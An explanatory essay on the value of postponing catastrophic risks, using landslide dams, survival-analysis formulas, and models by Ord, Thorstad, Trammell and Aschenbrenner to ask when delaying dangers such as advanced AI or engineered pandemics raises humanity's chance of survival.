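# The value of postponing a catastrophic risk without preventing it

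## What it means to postpone a catastrophe

Postponing a catastrophe means making it happen later without removing its cause. Many measures against large dangers do only this. Border closures can keep an epidemic off an island for a year, and sabotage can set back a nuclear weapons programme that its owner then resumes. Some people want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because they doubt that anyone can stop it for good and expect it to be safer if it arrives later. The value of such a measure depends largely on what happens in the meantime.

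Landslide dams provide real examples. A lake fills behind the debris, and days or weeks later the water breaks through. *The 1786 earthquake-triggered landslide dam and subsequent dam-break flood* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2005) reconstructs a case in Sichuan, south-western China, where an earthquake on June 1, 1786 brought a hillside down into the Dadu River. The dam was about 70 metres high and held for ten days before a strong aftershock broke it. According to historic records, more than 100,000 people died downstream. In 1967 a landslide on the Yalong River, also in Sichuan, formed a dam 175 metres high that could hold back about thirteen times as much water as the 1786 lake contained. It broke after nine days and killed nobody, because people had already left. Near Diexi, in 1933, a landslide dam held for 45 days, and the flood that followed killed at least 2,500 people.

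The valleys had different populations, and the 1786 death toll comes from old documents, so these figures cannot measure the value of an evacuation. Still, nobody died in the case with the shortest of the three delays, which suggests that the number of days gained is, by itself, a poor guide to a delay's value.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The terms for comparing delays come from survival analysis. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens within a stated period. Survival probability is the chance that it does not happen in that period, so it equals one minus the cumulative risk.

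The US Geological Survey page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a house with a 1% chance of a severe flood in any year. The chance of escaping a flood for the 30 years of a mortgage is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the cumulative risk is about 26%. Adding up thirty 1% chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts a house twice if it floods in two different years. In general, with a constant hazard rate h, the probability of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the survival probability is the product of the yearly chances of escape.

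Over a century, the same house has about a 37% chance of staying dry, and over a long enough period a flood becomes almost certain. The cumulative risk therefore depends heavily on when, if ever, exposure ends. Exposure ends when the danger falls to a low level, for example because a vaccine or a repair is in wide use. If the town finishes a good levee after 20 years, the house's cumulative risk is about 18%, and the remaining ten years of the mortgage add almost nothing. Some writers hold that humanity faces something similar, a "time of perils" in which risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) associates versions of that claim with Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord.

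A hazard rate doesn't determine when events will happen. On the Embarras River in Illinois, floods with a one-in-ten chance of occurring each year have come as little as 4 years apart and as much as 28. A decade without a catastrophe after a protective measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure lowered the hazard rate. The rate can also change over time. USGS notes that new reservoirs, paved ground and shifts in climate can all change how likely a flood of a given size is.

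### Risk from staying and risk from moving

State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent in it. Transition risk is danger attached to one step, such as first using a technology, and it ends once someone has taken the step. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls transition risk "step risk". The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody learns to deflect asteroids.

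Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who can have bypass surgery or go without it. Without surgery, the patient faces a state risk, a small chance of dying each day that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but this is a transition risk, which ends once the patient survives the procedure.

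With the disease, every month of waiting adds risk, so the patient has a reason to leave the condition as soon as possible. An operation, however, is exactly as dangerous next year as it is today unless the surgeon, the method or the patient's strength has changed. There is therefore no general presumption for or against postponing a transition risk, according to the EA Forum. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book *The Precipice*, suggested in a question that state risks need meeting as fast as possible and transition risks need managing as sustainably as possible. That works as a rule of thumb when the two come separately, but the patient faces both at once, because the heart is failing during the months spent waiting for a better surgeon.

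Bostrom compares creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to surgery, and the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day to the untreated disease. A reader can accept this comparison and still dispute how serious the disease is, since that depends on the aim. If the aim is to lengthen the lives of people now living, as in his paper, everyone is already dying and a cure is urgent. If the aim is to avoid human extinction, ordinary deaths do not count as part of the disease, and the yearly danger of waiting may be far smaller.

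Many dangers begin with a single event and continue after it. Once someone publishes a recipe for a dangerous virus, the public stays exposed until a vaccine reaches most people. Similarly, the world has lived with nuclear arsenals since the first atomic bomb was built. Delaying the start of exposure shortens the dangerous period if the end date stays the same. If both dates move by the same amount, the period comes later but lasts just as long.

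### What can happen during a delay

If nothing else changes while a danger is postponed, it only moves to a later date. But during the delay somebody may complete a defence, somebody may learn or decide something, or the danger may grow. More than one of these changes can happen during the same delay. Each later section examines one or more of these four possibilities.

Pure delay is a postponement that moves the danger and changes nothing else. The ten days in 1786 came close to it for the people who stayed by the river. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the mirror image, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces: if faster growth only brings forward the date of some risky experiments, cumulative risk stays the same. Pushing the date back by the same reasoning gains no safety either. (It does gain time alive, and the next section gives formulas for what that is worth.)

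Slowing risky work can reduce the total danger as well as delay it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that each extra experiment per year adds more danger than the one before. Suppose that danger rises with the square of the number of experiments in a year. Ten experiments in one year then carry 100 units of danger, while five a year for two years carry 50 in total. This reduction requires no new precautions, but it does depend on crowding being what makes the work dangerous.

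A delay is most clearly valuable when it gives people time to complete a defence. After the Sichuan earthquake of May 12, 2008, landslides blocked rivers and created new lakes, the largest of which, Tangjiashan, threatened about 1.3 million people. NASA Earth Observatory (2008) recounts that the authorities evacuated the ruined city of Beichuan below the lake, then drained the lake through the landslide by June 10. The flood wave passed safely through the larger city of Mianyang. The delay was valuable because the authorities knew how to drain the lake and could finish before the dam failed. Had the dam lasted only a few days, the same plan would have been worth much less. For software, researchers have measured both how much time defenders have and how much they need.

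Learning or deciding something can matter even if no defence gets built. At Tangjiashan, the rising water would sooner or later overtop the dam, but a drainage channel might weaken the dam and release the lake all at once. More time to study the dam could help the authorities choose. Bostrom's patient might wait for a safer operation, or might learn that the heart is in better shape than the doctors feared and that no operation is needed. Extra time to learn helps only if the findings could change what people do. A year of inquiry is no help to a government that has already made up its mind, just as tests are no help to a patient who will have the surgery next month whatever they show.

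A danger can also grow while it is postponed. The lake behind the landslide dam of 1786 rose more than 66 metres above the old river level before the dam burst. Landslide dams are an extreme case, because the water they hold back becomes the flood. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a similar worry about a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates while AI development is on hold, making a sudden jump possible when it resumes. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

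The other way is that different dangers continue during the delay, which make up the background risk of waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples, and argues that superintelligence could reduce most such risks if it went well. Delaying it would then tend to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large relative to all the others together, and to raise total risk if it is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related objection to studies that treat halting development as perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, a world that stops developing keeps the risk it has and forgoes whatever would have reduced it.

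### Why people value delay, and how one could tell

Advocates of delay usually have one or more of five things in mind.

- **Learning.** Researchers may find out how large a danger is, and which precautions work, before anyone has to rely on the answer.
- **Institutions.** Governments can write rules, train inspectors and rehearse a response, all of which takes years.
- **Political change.** A hostile government may fall or sign a treaty, and the reason for taking the dangerous step may go with it.
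- **Defensive technology.** Vaccines, software repairs and better detectors may reach wide use before the danger arrives.
- **Shorter exposure.** If the end of exposure has a date of its own, a later start leaves fewer dangerous years.

All of them can fail because the delay leaves people no better prepared. A measure that slows the defenders as much as the danger postpones the end of the dangerous period along with its start, so the gain disappears. The same happens if people prepare only once they can see the danger coming. A ten-year delay then adds ten years in which people ignore the danger, followed by the preparation they would have done anyway. So a case for delay needs to explain who will use the time and why they won't wait until the danger is visible.

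For floods, one could check much of this against records. USGS, which runs more than 7,500 streamgages, estimates hazard rates from the yearly peaks they record. Nobody has a comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI, and after an extinction no one would be left to compile one. The evidence for these risks has to come from substitutes, each with a different weakness.

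Mathematical theory makes the reasoning exact, but its conclusions hold only if its assumptions do, and a modest change in how risk varies over time can reverse them. Simulations can estimate how an epidemic would have gone with an earlier vaccine, which no one can observe, but the answer depends on the modellers' assumptions about how people would have behaved. Comparisons between places that delayed an epidemic and places that did not use actual deaths, but those places also differed in other ways. All of them could recover afterwards, so the comparisons may not apply to a catastrophe that allows no recovery.

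Software security has the most measurements, because defenders constantly repair flaws and researchers can time the repairs, but most individual flaws are far less serious than a pandemic. Nuclear programmes are closer in seriousness, but there have been few of them, governments kept much of the record secret, and nobody can observe when a country would have had a bomb without the sabotage or the treaty. The evidence on slowing AI is mostly expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely and make forecasts that cannot yet be checked against events.

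## What a delay is worth when nothing else changes

In the simplest case, a delay adds some safe years, and then events proceed as they would have without it. Let h be the constant hazard rate of a catastrophe that would end humanity, and let v be the value of one year in which humanity exists. What counts toward v depends on one's ethics, but we need to assume only that the values of different years can be added together.

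This year contributes v to the expected value of the future, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Next year contributes v only if humanity survives this one, so its expected contribution is v(1 − h), where h is the annual hazard rate. The year after contributes v(1 − h)^2, and so on. This infinite series adds up to v/h. At a hazard rate of 1%, humanity can expect 100 more years, and at 10% it can expect ten.

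If D safe years come first, they contribute vD for certain, and the future after them is the same as before, so the total is vD + v/h. The delay adds vD, the value of D ordinary years. Five safe years therefore add five years of value whether h is 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

The value of the delay doesn't depend on the hazard rate, because the catastrophe comes exactly D years later than it would have, whatever date that was. A higher hazard rate makes it more likely that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened during the safe years, but it also leaves survivors less expected time afterwards, and the two effects cancel.

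Permanently reducing the danger is worth far more than a short delay. If the hazard rate is 1% a year, permanently halving it would raise the expected future from 100 years to 200. A pure delay would have to last a century to add as much.

The philosopher David Thorstad gets the same result in a different way in *High risk, low reward*. The paper is about existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Its Simple Model, which Thorstad credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, uses centuries as its unit of time, so v is now the value of a century and r is the chance of extinction in each one. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That is 4v at a risk of 20% per century and 999v at 0.1%.

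Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, and the value of the future rises by fv, from v(1 − r)/r to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of it is worth one century, and removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. This is the vD result again, since making this century safe without changing the later risk is a hundred-year delay.

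Thorstad aims to show that people who think existential risk is very high can't infer from this that reducing it is enormously valuable. This inference is even harder to defend when the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years if the risk is 20% per century and about fifty years if it is 2%, because the expected future is longer when the risk is lower.

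### When progress waits as well

So far we have assumed that each year has the same value. If life is improving, a delay that holds up progress along with the danger also postpones the better years, and its value depends on what happens at the end of humanity's future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve, v(t), whose height is the value per year at time t. The curve runs from the present, t = 0, to the date at which humanity ends, τ, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. The curve's height is v0 now and vτ at the end.

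Ord uses the word "advancement" for a change that makes everything in the future happen earlier by a small interval, δt. A delay is an advancement with a negative δt. It shifts the curve of value over time to the right and fills the gap with a flat stretch at today's value, v0.

Suppose that humanity will end soon after it invents some very destructive technology. A delay of d years then postpones the end along with everything else. It adds d years at today's yearly value, v0, and takes nothing away, so it is worth v0 × d. If the end date is fixed, say because a large asteroid is on its way, the delay still adds those years, but the last d years, each worth vτ, are lost. The delay is then worth (v0 − vτ) × d, which is negative if the final years would be better than the present. For example, if they would be ten times as good, a one-year delay gains the value of one present year when the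 end date moves and loses the value of nine when it is fixed.

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), a non-mathematical companion essay, compares speeding up progress, when this also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. A delay adds a track near the start. The essay lists the death of the sun, supervolcanoes and asteroids as possible ends whose timing progress would not change, and nuclear war and the premature exhaustion of resources as ends that progress would bring forward. It does not assess which kind is more likely.

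Ord also notes that jumping ahead by some interval might skip the risk of that interval, which could make an advancement good even when it brings the end forward. Conversely, a delay may add years that carry dangers of their own. If those years have a hazard rate b, and the years after them have the old rate h, the delay is worth (1 − (1 − b)^D) × (v/b − v/h), which is positive only when b is lower than h. With h at 1%, five years of waiting at half that rate are worth about 2.5 years, instead of the five they would be worth with no hazard. Five years of waiting at 2% reduce expected value by about 4.8 years. Growth models in which technology drives the hazard are relevant to how large b is likely to be.

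A one-year shift is worth about the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher value per year. A change in the chance of survival, by contrast, scales the expected value of everything that comes afterwards. Ord estimates that if humanity lasts a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is roughly as important as improving the chance of surviving the near term by one in a million. So a delay is worth far more if it also raises the chance of survival, which it can do only if the danger eventually ends.

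### When the danger has an end date

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year until year 30, when a defence comes into wide use and the risk becomes negligible. Humanity's chance of survival is 0.99^30, about 74.0%. If the danger begins five years later and the defence still arrives in year 30, there are only 25 dangerous years, and the chance of survival rises by 3.8 percentage points to 0.99^25, about 77.8%. If the defence also arrives five years later, there are 30 dangerous years again and the gain is zero.

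| Danger begins | Defence arrives | Dangerous years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 30 | 30 | 74.0% |
| Year 5 | Year 30 | 25 | 77.8% |
| Year 5 | Year 32 | 27 | 76.2% |
| Year 5 | Year 35 | 30 | 74.0% |
| Year 5 | Year 40 | 35 | 70.3% |

Each year of delay to the defence reduces the gain in the chance of survival from postponing the catastrophe by about three-quarters of a percentage point. In the last row, the defence is ten years late, perhaps because its funders lost interest once the danger looked distant, so postponing the catastrophe lowers the chance of survival overall.

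The value of the 3.8 points depends on how long humanity would last after year 30. If it would last only another century, they add 3.8 years to its expected future, which is less than the five years that the basic result gives for any five-year delay. If it would last another million years, which Ord gives as roughly the lifespan of a typical species, they add about 38,000 years. If the defence also slips by the full five years, the 3.8 points disappear and the delay adds only five years.

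Thorstad works out the general case under the name of the time of perils. In his model, N is the number of perilous centuries, r is the risk in each of them, and V_SAFE is the value of a future at the much lower risk that follows. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The part before the plus sign is worth less than one century. The part after it is the added chance of surviving the perilous period, multiplied by the value of the future after that period. This second part is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten and 0.4 when it lasts twenty. If the later risk is 1% instead, the same cut is worth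 1.6 centuries when the period lasts two.

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and might do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

Setting f to 1 in the formula gives the value of a hundred-year delay that does not change the date of safety. For a two-century period of peril followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, that delay is worth about 160 centuries. If the delay also postpones safety by a century, it is worth one century.

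### Whether a low-risk period would last

A value of 160 centuries requires risk to fall steeply and stay low. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis that this will happen "probably false". In the later version of the paper, he claims only that nobody has supported it well. People who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. On the face of it, then, they should expect risk to rise, unless they have some reason to think humanity will learn to manage it.

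One proposed reason is that humanity will grow wiser, as Carl Sagan hoped and as Ord argues in his account of civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this argument short on detail. India and China, for example, each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting either with the rest of the world under one government would increase the population its rulers look after less than sevenfold. Even if concern about extinction rose in proportion, the increase would be much smaller than the hypothesis needs.

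Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another, economic reason, arguing that richer societies spend more on safety because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model consumption drives the risk, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. He adds that the model's optimistic results assume societies allocate resources optimally, although safety is a global public good that each country would prefer others to pay for.

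Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars.

These objections are good reasons not to assume that a safe era is coming. But they leave out the possibility that advanced AI could bring one about, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote as too large a subject for the paper. The gap is important because few other proposed causes could plausibly reduce risk so steeply so soon.

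Richard Yetter-Chappell, another philosopher, replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In the thirty-year example, someone who assigns a 1% chance to a million safe years after year 30 should still value the 3.8 points at about 380 years, far more than the five years that a pure delay adds.

If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, humanity's chance of lasting another million years would be about one in 10^969, and hardly anyone could justify that much confidence that humanity won't last that long. Suppose someone instead thinks a permanent 20% risk and a permanent 0.1% risk are equally likely. The expected future is then about 500 centuries, the average of four centuries at the higher risk and 999 at the lower. Using a single rate halfway between the two would give about nine centuries. The lower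 risk supplies nearly all of the value, so even a modest probability of it matters a great deal.

Thorstad answered in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He points out that anyone can name unlikely scenarios with enormous stakes, including terrible ones, and that naming a scenario is no evidence for it. The strong version of the hypothesis also combines four claims: that risk this century is roughly 10–20%, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will then stay low without exception for a million years or more. He sees no obvious case for giving this combination a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. In the comments, Yetter-Chappell protests that his 1% was an illustration. He meant that a paper can find the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" without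 showing that the stakes are low.

Both can be right, since Yetter-Chappell describes how expected value works and Thorstad disputes what probability to put in. In the thirty-year example, if the credence in a million safe years is about one in 7,600, the gain in survival is worth about as much as the five extra years. At one in 100,000, the gain in survival adds less than half a year.

The case for delay also depends on the defence arriving on its original date. Someone who sees a 1% chance of lasting safety, and a 10% chance that the defence keeps its date once the danger is postponed, puts the chance of both at only 0.1%. The 3.8 points are then worth about 38 years, assuming the defence otherwise slips by the full five years.

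### What delay is worth to people now alive

Many people care much less about whether future generations exist than about the people who already do. For someone already alive, a delay is worth less than its length, because they would eventually die of something else anyway. Suppose a person would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, but faces a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 1% a year and no defence in prospect. They can expect about 33.1 more years. A five-year delay raises that to about 34.7, a gain of roughly a year and a half. Someone with ten years left gains about four months, so in this calculation the young gain most from a delay. The calculation leaves out any years the postponed technology might have added to people's lives, which Bostrom's timing models include.

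In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the danger to people alive today. They use Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world population should stay below nine billion until 2035. The average US citizen's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

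On those figures, postponing all three dangers by ten years would add about four months to the expected life of someone with 40 years left. That is a small gain for one person, but it adds up to a great many years of life across a whole population. Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on these dangers, even if future generations count for nothing. They acknowledge that their inputs are judgements, and that the worst of the danger from AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, which would make the next ten years safer than the constant rate implies.

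### What discounting does to the answer

Economists usually give future benefits less weight the later they arrive, often by several percent a year. This changes the value of a delay considerably, because the extra years come when the catastrophe would otherwise have struck, on average a century away at a hazard rate of 1%. With a discount rate of ρ, a short delay is worth roughly vD × h/(h + ρ). At a discount rate of 3% a year, a five-year delay is worth about 1.2 present years if the hazard rate is 1%, about 3.6 if it is 10% and about 0.15 if it is 0.1%. The hazard rate no longer drops out, so a delay is worth more when the danger is greater.

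Discounting has a much larger effect on the long future. At the same discount rate, all the years after year 30 are together worth only about 14 present years, however many there are. The 3.8-percentage-point gain in survival is then worth about half a year instead of 38,000 years.

Whether to discount in this way is therefore one of the most important choices in the calculation. Ord accepts discounting money, because it earns interest and matters less to people who are already rich, but these reasons do not apply to wellbeing. Uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a better reason, but the hazard rate already accounts for it, so a discount would count it twice. The remaining reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Ord rejects it because he thinks people deserve equal treatment whenever they live, and he cites experiments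 in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits to others arrived.

Forethought considers how pure time preference affects the case for speeding up progress when doing so also brings the end forward. People now benefit at the expense of people at the end, who lose a year. A delay benefits people at the end at the expense of people now, so a society that discounts the future heavily enough may refuse it even though it would increase total value.

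Thorstad observes that people who doubt the overriding importance of the far future don't need pure time preference if they think existential risk is high and will stay high. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, a benefit ten centuries away has only about a tenth of the expected value of the same benefit today.

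## Growth models in which slowing all technology adds danger

The value of a delay depends on how dangerous the years of waiting are, and the formulas above take that danger as given. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate depends on how advanced the world's technology is, so halting technology keeps the hazard rate at its current level. They conclude that anyone concerned about humanity's long-run survival should usually want broad technological progress to speed up. This conclusion depends on dangerous and protective technologies advancing at the same pace, and their paper includes a case where the conclusion fails.

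### Time spent at each level of technology

In the simplest version, "technology" covers everything people know how to do, including engineering a pathogen and making a vaccine against it. Each level of technology, A, has its own hazard rate, δ(A). An advance raises the hazard rate if it adds more danger than protection, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

If dangerous technologies arrive before the means of controlling them, the hazard rate rises and then falls as technology advances. Humanity's chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard, or the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. Slower progress increases X because it lengthens the time spent at each level of technology without changing the hazard rate at that level, and faster progress reduces X by shortening that time.

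Suppose the world must pass through five levels with hazard rates of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.2% a year, after which the danger is negligible. If the world spends ten years at each level, X is 10 × 2.4%, or 0.24.

| Time at each level | Years until safety | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20 years | 100 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 40 years | 200 | 0.96 | 38% |
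| Forever at the first level | Never | No limit | 0% |

A world that stopped at the first level would have a 67% chance of lasting two centuries, compared with 38% in the row above, but only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years, because its danger would never end. Any hazard rate that stays above some fixed positive level makes catastrophe certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

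A temporary halt is much less harmful. Ten extra years at the first level, followed by ten at each of the others, would lower the chance of survival from 79% to 77%.

People living through faster progress could easily think it was more dangerous. In the example, the world that spends ten years at each level has a 16% risk of catastrophe in its first thirty years, compared with 9% for the world that spends twenty. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility of an "illusion of risky growth". They also note that caring about the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

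If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the speed of growth affects when a catastrophe happens but not whether it does. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce extinction risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises as the economy grows. If the hazard rate starts from zero, halving the growth rate lengthens humanity's expected survival by about 41%. Slowing growth then has the same kind of value as a pure delay, since it adds years without preventing the catastrophe.

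### When safety has its own timetable

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology. The factor x falls over time as policies and tools make the world safer, whatever happens to the rest of technology. They set x to 1/(1 + t)^2, where t is the time from now, and let A grow as (1 + t)^k. The cumulative hazard is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

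With k at 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. That chance falls to zero if k is 1.5 and rises to 37% if technology is held still, with k at 0. A permanent halt is safest here because protection keeps improving during it, whereas in the five-level example protection stops improving along with everything else.

So whether a delay helps or harms depends on which technologies it delays relative to others. In the earlier thirty-year example, too, postponing the danger improved the chance of survival only if the defence was delayed by less. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for managing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones.

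The 2019 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, builds the idea into its hazard rate, which equals a constant × C^ε / H^β. C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety goods such as laboratory containment, and the exponents measure how strongly each affects the hazard rate. If both exponents are 1, doubling C and H together leaves the hazard rate unchanged, while doubling H alone halves it.

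*AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk, which goes further than the paper does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result concerns technology as a whole and is no argument against regulating risky technologies. They also think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. A slowdown in AI alone would be closer to their main model if AI were also driving most protective research.

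*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same accounting to an AI company that divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which in one worked example gives a 75% chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. One proposed rule reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous AI model. In ten versions of the scenario with productive safety research, the rule lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

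Gan also calculates the value of a month's pause when development then continues as before. The pause reduces hazard by the protection learned in that month multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, but it adds the danger of keeping the current model for another month. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause removes about 0.12 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002. By month 16 it adds more than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced. These figures illustrate the calculation but aren't evidence that safety research is productive, because Gan chose its productivity to match the forecasters' judgements.

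A pause can also help without any learning if the company catches up afterwards. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. A company that waits a year at the start then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about an overhang would dispute.

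### Richer societies and safety spending

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model includes Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies buy more safety. Technology, A, sets the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction x of that to consume. The rest goes to safety, for instance through pandemic detection or a ban on a risky production process. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α. Better technology therefore raises the hazard rate if x stays the same, but lowers it if society holds consumption steady and puts every gain into safety.

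While people are poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, which can lower the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises with income and later falls.

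The planner needn't care much about distant generations, but the value of extra consumption has to fall quickly as consumption rises. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a parameter, γ. At γ = 1.5, which the paper uses in its simulation, doubling a person's consumption makes a further unit worth about 65% less. If γ is 1 or lower, the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

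In this version, faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes the planner stricter in advance, because a richer future is worth more to protect. The simulation begins in 1949 and assumes 2% growth a year and a hazard rate that is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. It gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

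By the same arithmetic, ten years at a standstill would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. Permanently halving the growth rate would double the time spent at each level and lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 42%, or further if the planner also became less strict. Lasting slowdowns are therefore much more dangerous in this model than short ones. A ten-year delay would make up for its added risk if it improved people's defences even modestly.

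In the simulation, more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the hazard rate peaks, and the rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year. To achieve even that decline, the planner must hold consumption growth to about 0.8% a year, when 2% is possible, for as long as the danger lasts.

It is doubtful that governments would behave like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that spending on existential safety has risen from almost nothing three centuries ago. They cite Ord's estimate of about $100 million in 2020 but consider it far too low because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures taken mainly for other reasons. Even several hundred times that amount would be a tiny share of the world economy.

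*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, lists reasons to expect too little spending on safety. Countries are tempted to leave safety to others, a point Thorstad also raised. Companies earn more from new capabilities than from defences that also protect their rivals. Governments may underestimate the danger, and they get little credit for disasters that don't happen. Leigh concludes that the mix of technologies matters more than growth in the abstract.

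These failures don't necessarily reverse the model's conclusion. A government that always spent a tenth of the right amount would still spend more as its country got richer, and faster growth would still make that increase come sooner. But the wealth effect disappears if something other than wealth determines how much people spend on safety. In a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a policy failure could make slowing down the safer choice, but say it would have to be severe and lasting.

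A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests instead spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same. This would lower the risk during the dangerous period without making that period longer, and the commenter thinks most people who worry about existential risk are already trying to do it. If this option is available, a general slowdown has to be compared with it as well as with doing nothing.

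### Danger from the act of inventing

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk, such as the danger of a laboratory experiment on a new virus, with a hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Moving twice as fast through some stretch of technology halves the time it takes and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total danger of the stretch by 2^(ζ − 1).

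At ζ = 0, speed has no effect on the hazard rate, so moving twice as fast halves the total danger, as in the state-risk model. At ζ = 1, the total danger is the same at any speed. The economist Charles Jones models invention this way, as a game of Russian roulette in which each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Only cancelling an experiment removes its risk. At ζ = 2, the convex case in the earlier example of crowded experiments, moving at half speed halves the total danger.

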